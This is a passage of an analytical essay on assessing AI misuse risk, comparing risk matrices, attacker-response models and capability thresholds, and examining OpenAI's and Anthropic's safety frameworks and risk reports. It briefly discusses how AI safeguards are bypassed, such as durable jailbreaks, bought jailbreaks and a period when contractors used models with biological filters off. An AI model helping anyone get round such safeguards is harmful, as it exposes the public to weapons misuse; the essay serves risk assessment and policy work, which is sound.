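A simpler method is to show experts the new AI model, tell them everything testers know about it, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. Critics of the detailed approach argue that this would be at least as accurate. An expert considering the whole problem can allow for the fact that profitable attacks attract more criminals, or that companies spend more on defence after heavy losses. A risk model that fixes each factor separately leaves these effects out. The critics also doubt that agreement on the small questions is worth much, because experts who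 agree about every stage of an attack but not about the total disagree about how the stages combine, which the modellers have already decided for them.

Supporters of the detailed approach reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. When asked for a total, experts may each imagine a different kind of attack, so their answers differ for reasons unrelated to the AI. Some older research on expert judgement also found that dividing a question into parts improves the answers, though nobody has shown that this holds for AI risk. A company also can't use a total alone to decide whether to work on phishing or ransomware. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that published figures let other experts find the exact number they dispute.

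The critics seem to be right about accuracy, at least for now, because the model leaves out effects that everyone expects to be large, and treating the rest precisely can't make up for that. The supporters have the better case on usefulness. An assessor can also easily combine the two methods by asking the same experts for the total and for the parts. A large gap between the answers would show that the model had left something out or that the experts hadn't thought the matter through. For common crimes such as ransomware, the next year's losses would provide some evidence about which answer was closer.

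Murray and colleagues hope that AI will follow nuclear power and aviation, where engineers refined their risk calculations over decades. The first large risk study of American reactors appeared in 1975. Critics disputed its probabilities, but it found that minor failures contributed more to the danger than the single large accident regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor failures. This history is a fair argument for publishing imperfect numbers, but misuse differs from reactor safety because attackers search for the weakest part of a safety system.

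### Cox's criticisms of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, published two critiques in 2008 that together cover most of these methods. In the first, he argued that risk matrices, grids like NIST's, often do a poor job of ranking risks, which is what people want them for.

He complains that a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Worse, it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a developer counts a yearly chance of 10% or more as high likelihood, and 1,000 or more deaths as high severity. A risk that is low on both is rated Low, and a risk that is high on only one is rated Medium. A 9% chance of 900 deaths is then Low, with an expected toll of 81 deaths a year, while a 90% chance of 10 deaths is Medium, with an expected toll of 9.

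Cox showed that such reversals are most common when likely events tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely. In that case a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the line between low and high, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both is rated Low, and the product of its scores is about 0.14. A risk with 0.65 and 0.1 is rated Medium, but its product is only 0.065. Every risk rated Low in this example is larger than every risk rated Medium. Misuse of AI probably has a similar pattern, with many small frauds and few mass killings, so the criticism is especially relevant here.

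Cox also objected that a matrix doesn't show where to spend money, because it omits what each safeguard costs and how much it would achieve. Ranking the three adversaries by exact numbers has the same problem. Suppose a filter would stop 90% of the added harm from novices, 50% of that from scientists and 10% of that from states. It would prevent the most harm from novices, who rank lowest, at 0.162 units a year, compared with 0.125 from scientists and 0.03 from states.

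His remaining objection was that the ratings are partly subjective. If an attack will probably kill nobody but might kill thousands, a cautious assessor may rate it severe and a less cautious one may rate it moderate, without either being wrong.

Defenders of matrices can reply that nobody should use one for fine comparisons. A grid helps a committee discard trivial risks quickly and explain its reasons to people who don't work with probabilities. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and that their results may be very coarse. Better design also helps. One of Cox's conditions for a matrix is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Designers can also make each level ten times the one below, which suits harms that range from one death to millions. Two risks in the same cell could still differ by a factor of almost 100, since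 likelihood and severity can each vary by a factor of almost ten within a cell.

These replies justify using a matrix as a first filter, provided the assessor keeps the numbers or reasons behind each rating, but not as the way to decide whether a new model adds an acceptable amount of risk. That decision often depends on a difference too small to change a rating.

### When attackers respond

Cox's second critique addressed a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used to prioritize protection against terrorism: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Both the calculation for the three adversaries and the SaferAI model have essentially this form.

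But attackers choose what to do partly based on the other two terms. Suppose ten groups a year use a company's model to plan attacks and 5% succeed, resulting in 0.5 successful attacks a year. If the company blocks all ten groups, then by the formula it has prevented 0.5 attacks a year. But if the groups switch to an openly released model that gives them a 4% chance of success, they still carry out 0.4 successful attacks a year, and the company has prevented only 0.1. The platform in the chikungunya case switched in this way.

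Attackers may also know things that the assessor doesn't, and multiplying average estimates can then understate the risk. Suppose the assessor sees a 50% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious hole, and an attack succeeds 10% of the time if the hole exists and never otherwise. Each year, ten groups probe the model and attack only if they find the hole. On average there are five attacks a year with a 5% chance of success, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25 successful attacks a year. That is half the correct figure of 0.5 (0.5 × 10 × 0.1), because the attacks happen only when the hole exists.

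One reply is that these are faults in how people fill in the formula. An assessor can re-estimate attempts after each change in the safeguards, and can calculate the harm separately for a model with a hole and a model without one. This works in both examples only because the attackers' responses were known. NIST says that adversaries can respond to defences by delaying, picking a less protected target, committing more resources or changing their method, and that the responses of sophisticated adversaries aren't always predictable.

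Another approach is to model an attacker who sees the defences and then picks the best remaining option. This directly addresses Cox's objection and is useful for modelling a well-informed state or a professional gang. It fits a lone novice less well, since he may not know his options and may persist with a bad plan because a particular weapon fascinates him. Assuming he is perfectly rational could exaggerate how easily he would find another route and make a useful safeguard look pointless.

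An assessor who can't tell which kind of attacker to expect can calculate both extremes. In the example of the ten groups, blocking them prevents 0.5 attacks a year if they all give up and 0.1 if they all switch. A safeguard that is justified by preventing 0.1 attacks a year is justified in either case. If it is justified only near 0.5, the developer needs evidence about what blocked users do next before relying on the estimate.

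## Whether likelihood should be scored apart from capability

A developer can avoid many questions about likelihood, such as what blocked users do next, by acting on capability alone. It then applies the required safeguards to any model that reaches a capability threshold, even if few people seem likely to misuse it. Alternatively, it can estimate likelihood separately and let that estimate affect its decision.

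### The case for acting on capability alone

Supporters of this approach argue that intent is hard to observe and can change faster than a developer can withdraw a model, that developers know little about adversaries, and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

Testers can measure a model's capability by giving it the same task repeatedly, but they have no similar test for whether a stranger wants to kill people. Intent is often unclear even when the developer has the person's messages. Anthropic could not be certain whether the scientists in its September 2026 biological cases intended harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

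An assessor can estimate likelihood without knowing what any one person wants. Insurers price burglary cover without knowing who the burglars are, because they know how many burglaries there were last year. Capability, like intent, is hard to observe. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted to significant uncertainty about how much its best models would help a real adversary. It was unsure how skilled adversaries are, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and testers had to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

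Insurers have thousands of claims to work from, but the record of mass-casualty chemical and biological attacks is consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from almost zero to about 6%. For rare attacks, the difficulty of observing intent justifies giving likelihood as a wide range, but not leaving it out. That difficulty matters much less for ransomware and fraud, which are common enough for assessors to count how often they happen.

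Intent can also change quickly. A state that keeps weapons in reserve might decide to use them within days of a war breaking out, and by then its scientists may have had a model's help for a year. The developer of a closed model can reply that it can act quickly too. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors had obtained a key to its models, it contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But the route had been open for several weeks before an outsider told the company, so most of the delay may come before the developer notices a problem.

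This is a strong argument for building safeguards before anyone seems to want the capability. It doesn't show that a closed model's safeguards must always be at their strictest, since the developer can tighten them later. The argument is much stronger for openly released weights.

Developers have some intelligence on adversaries. NIST looks to government agencies for estimates of attempts, but Anthropic argues that AI providers increasingly see threats that governments can't, according to Scripps News. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Still, a developer sees only its own users. An intelligence agency might know about a group that is still choosing a model, but not about the requests the group later makes. Developers and agencies would therefore make better estimates if they shared what they knew.

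A version of the argument based more on distrust of developers is that they benefit from concluding that few people will attack, and outsiders can't easily prove them wrong. Test results are harder to distort, but developers can also change the threshold. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic acknowledged its models may give relevant adversaries significant uplift, but judged that they didn't meet the narrower threshold for novel weapons it had adopted in May. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Acting on capability alone therefore gives developers less room for convenient judgements, but doesn't rule them out.

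The remaining argument is that if one attack could kill millions of people, a developer shouldn't rely on nobody trying. OpenAI similarly accepts in its Preparedness Framework that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

On its own, this would justify blocking far too much. A nuclear weapon could also kill huge numbers of people, yet OpenAI sets no capability threshold for nuclear risks. One reason it gives is that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. That is a judgement about how likely an attacker is to succeed, so OpenAI has already used likelihood to choose which capabilities to watch.

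Supporters can reply that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Anthropic was able to cut its biology blocks two months after launching Fable 5, but no one can undo a pandemic. This is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't settle how cautious a developer should be, because blocking research has downsides too. In February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon, and warned that doing so could seriously harm society by slowing beneficial life-science research.

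### The case for a separate score

Some people want likelihood scored separately because a model's capability harms nobody until someone uses it. One objection is that capability affects how many people attempt misuse, since an impressive model may tempt those who would otherwise have given up. But an assessor who looks only at capability would miss this effect, so it is better to estimate the number of attempts with and without the model.

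Thresholds also rest on assumptions about who will try. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes what a model can do for a novice, and OpenAI associates it with the risk that terrorist attacks by non-state groups will become significantly more likely and more frequent. That follows only if some of these groups want to carry out such attacks and lack of skill is stopping them. Anthropic considers likelihood even earlier, when it chooses which threats to cover. It looks for threats with high potential damage and a high likelihood of causing it, and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

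A defender of thresholds could argue that the best time to make assumptions about likelihood is when thresholds are set, because no product is waiting to launch. A developer that reconsiders likelihood before every release does so when it has the most to lose from answering "high". Mowshowitz recalls that the original idea was for companies to agree in advance what they would do if a given event occurred, and complains that they haven't stuck to it. Deciding in advance is an advantage, but a developer can keep it while publishing who it expects to attempt misuse. It can then review that estimate on fixed dates instead of just before a launch.

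The most practical argument for scoring likelihood separately is that a developer can't match safeguards to the risk if it knows only what a model can do. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year in lost research and halves the chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The filter is worth having if the yearly chance of the attack without it is more than 1%, because halving a 1% chance prevents an expected $50 million of damage a year.

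If the evidence is compatible with any likelihood from 0.1% to 6%, the assessor can't tell whether the filter is worth its cost, and opponents of separate scoring can fairly question its value. But if the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter is worthwhile at any yearly chance above 0.01%, which is below the whole range. The assessor can then recommend the filter without a more precise estimate, provided there is good reason to believe the likelihood is at least 0.01%. The historical record sets no lower limit, so that reason has to come from another source, such as intelligence about existing weapons programmes.

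Some researchers have tried to connect capability thresholds to likelihood directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the problem into six parameters. These include the number of actors with the resources and intent, their technical and operational success rates, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and how many people might die. The figures come from case studies, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. In February, Anthropic cited this work as preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, but warned that the methods still leave a great deal of uncertainty. Even so, a model like this lets a critic see whether a disagreement is about the number of terrorists or the AI's capability.

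### OpenAI's two steps

Most developers with a policy consider both capability and likelihood. OpenAI, for example, uses capability to decide whether a model needs safeguards, then considers likelihood when deciding whether those safeguards are good enough.

Before any of this, OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track most closely. The risk from a capability must meet five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
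- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new: existing tools, such as those of 2021, don't allow the same harm at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same adversary;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

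None of these addresses how likely the harm is. "Plausible" requires only a path to the harm, so even one that someone would follow once in a thousand years could qualify.

When a model might reach a threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI's staff test it and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the group decides that the model has reached the High level, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development.

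At this point, OpenAI promises to evaluate how likely severe harm is in the planned release, with the safeguards in place. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. To show that malicious users are under control, they can argue that such users won't get the help they want, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't use it to cause severe harm. The last argument is about intent, so OpenAI would have to support it with something other than a capability test.

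OpenAI can't use a belief that few people want to attack as a reason to skip the safeguards, because it considers that belief only after capability has triggered them. The weakness is that OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number or time period, so two members of the committee could both be satisfied with the safeguards while one expected a severe attack every 50 years and the other every 5,000.

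OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's model would be as capable as before, but it would add less risk because adversaries would have an alternative. So the strength of the safeguards can depend on what else an adversary could use, even after capability has triggered them.

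### What “cannot rule out” means

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances, and the company had reached this conclusion the night before. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

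"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence about capability. OpenAI's tests had not given it enough reason to say that Astra was below the threshold. A developer could honestly use the phrase whether it thought the chance that its model was above the threshold was 5% or 95%. A developer with poor tests might be unable to rule out much, even for a weak model.

The phrase does not indicate how many people would use the model in an attack or get past its safeguards. Suppose a model above the threshold has a 5% chance of leading to a severe attack in a given year, and a model below it has a 0.1% chance. If the model has a 5% chance of being above the threshold, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.3% (0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.1%). If it has a 95% chance of being above the threshold, the yearly chance of an attack is about 4.8%. With fewer willing attackers, both yearly chances would be lower,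 but the developer's statement would be the same.

OpenAI was still right to act before it was sure. If it had waited, its staff would have kept using a possibly dangerous model without the stricter controls, which would have been much worse than delaying some internal work. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. That settled the question about capability, but it didn't make an attack any more likely than it had been in August.

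Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025. In its trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. That was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them. If it had acted only on proven capability, it would have released Opus 4 with weaker safeguards.

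### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's Risk Reports have separate entries for how much damage each threat could do and how likely that damage is. The company then gives a verbal rating of the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. The table combines the February report with accounts of the August one by The Next Web and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog:

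| | Known chemical and biological weapons | Novel ones |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold in February | models "potentially do meet" it | not met |
| Rating published in February | very low but not negligible | low, with substantial uncertainty |
| February rating as revised in August | low | – |
| Rating in August | low | low, with substantial uncertainty |

In February, Anthropic gave known weapons a lower rating than novel weapons, although known weapons were the area where its models might have crossed the threshold. It had built filters against known weapons and argued that they worked. For novel weapons, it relied mainly on the models not being capable enough.

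Readers therefore can't tell from "very low" whether Anthropic expected few people to try, expected most to fail in the laboratory, or trusted its filters. The reasoning after the rating for known weapons is almost all about the filters. Anthropic assumed that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so would need a jailbreak that kept working. It knew of no such jailbreak made public since May 2025. It thought other routes, such as buying a secret jailbreak, stealing the model's weights or misusing a vetted customer's account, were less likely. It gave no figure for how many attempts it expected.

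Anthropic's way of choosing threats also leaves out cyber misuse, which has no chapter or rating in the August report, as ai.rud.is points out. Yet that same month, OpenAI was restricting its work on Astra because of cyber capability. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic should cover them anyway. The disagreement is about severity and likelihood, since neither company doubts that its models are good at hacking.

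Outside review has so far helped little with the weapons ratings. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the February report's rating of very low for automated research, but it didn't review the chemical and biological sections. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request external reviews of the reports since April 2026. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust hadn't requested one for August and thought it should next time.

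### Contractors without filters

Anthropic changed the February rating for known weapons because of a mistake it had found in its own systems. It pays outside companies to supply people who test its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run on any of these people's conversations. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access without these filters and exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so the company had no list of suspicious conversations to check.

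The outside companies had vetted these workers, and many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated adversaries Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that an adversary could probably have got a job with one of these companies before April 2026.

In February, Anthropic had described the users it deliberately exempted from its filters. Not counting US government users with security clearances, up to 10,000 worked for one life-sciences company and a few hundred worked elsewhere. The assessment omitted contractors, who were about five times as numerous as the exempted users outside government.

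The rating rose because of access, not because the February models were more capable than Anthropic had thought. The contractors had a close to 100% chance of getting past the safeguards, one of the steps between wanting to cause harm and succeeding. An assessor who looked only at capability would have had no reason to change the estimate. A supporter of thresholds could reply that the threshold called for filters, the filters were off, and an ordinary inspection would have found this. That is a good argument for inspections, but an inspector who found the gap would still have to decide how much it mattered, which depends on who the contractors were and what they wanted.

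Under the invented figures used earlier, one adult in 100,000 wants to carry out a biological attack and 5% of those try. If the 50,000 contractors were like everyone else, they would include, on average, 0.5 people who want to carry out an attack and 0.025 who would try, which suggests little danger. But someone looking for a model without filters would have had a reason to apply for the job if they had known or guessed that the filters were off, and one such applicant would matter more than the other 49,999 people combined.

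Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the workers had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence about workers who asked openly dangerous questions outside their assigned tasks. It is much weaker evidence about an adversary who took a red-teaming job, because that person's requests would have looked like part of the work. If one of the 378 red-teaming conversations was malicious, staff had about an 8% chance of picking it (30 ÷ 378).

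Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. The cell in Yemen that used Claude for rocket software divided its work similarly.

The discovery also led Anthropic to consider it more likely that its other safeguards have similar gaps it doesn't know about. Its misalignment rating rose in August for a related reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the rating from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. The ratings therefore partly measure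 how much Anthropic trusts its own assessment, and it would be clearer to report that separately from the chance of an attack.

### Multiplying small chances

For novel weapons, Anthropic went further in August and estimated likelihood in numbers. Mowshowitz describes the calculation:

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given adversary makes a well-resourced attempt | 1–10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1–10% |
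| Someone then releases it, deliberately or by accident | 5–20% per decade |

The estimated chance of a catastrophe ranges from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each adversary, so the totals correspond to about ten adversaries. With thirty adversaries, each total would be about three times as high.

Mowshowitz doubts several of these figures. He thinks a large state that believes it could succeed is more than 10% likely to make an attempt, because Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. He adds that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps and how often each adversary tries, and that accidental releases have happened before. Anthropic could reply that an existing programme may be working on ordinary weapons rather than something worse than COVID-19.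 But if the chance of an attempt were 50%, the upper estimate would rise from 1 in 50 per decade to 1 in 10.

Even within Anthropic's own range, expected losses differ greatly. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. For a catastrophe of that size, a chance of 1 in 50 per decade means an expected loss of about $32 billion a year, while 1 in 20,000 means about $80 million. Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise both figures at least tenfold.

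### Low likelihood and high severity

Anthropic described the whole sequence leading to a novel-weapons catastrophe as highly unlikely, but still made the threat one of its four priorities because of the damage it could do and because there might be little warning. A developer can therefore score likelihood separately from capability and still prioritize a threat that is unlikely but severe.

A low likelihood can hide a severe harm when someone rounds "highly unlikely" down to "won't happen", or enters it in a grid like NIST's, which rates such an attack Low. Multiplying likelihood by harm avoids this, since a 0.2% chance a year of losing $16 trillion is still an expected loss of $32 billion a year. Besides publishing separate scores for capability and likelihood, developers can use capability to set a minimum level of safeguards for the most severe harms. Estimates of likelihood could then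 help them decide how much to add above the minimum, such as how strictly to vet users or how many borderline requests to block.

One objection is that a fixed minimum hides the assumption that the likelihood can never be low enough to ignore. If an attack really had a one-in-a-billion chance, the safeguards would block useful research with almost no benefit. A developer should therefore be able to lower the minimum, depending on why the estimate is low. OpenAI can give nuclear weapons less attention partly because fissile material is hard to get, and that will probably still be true next year. An estimate that is low only because no known group seems interested could be wrong within a week, so it shouldn't be enough to remove a safeguard that takes months to rebuild.
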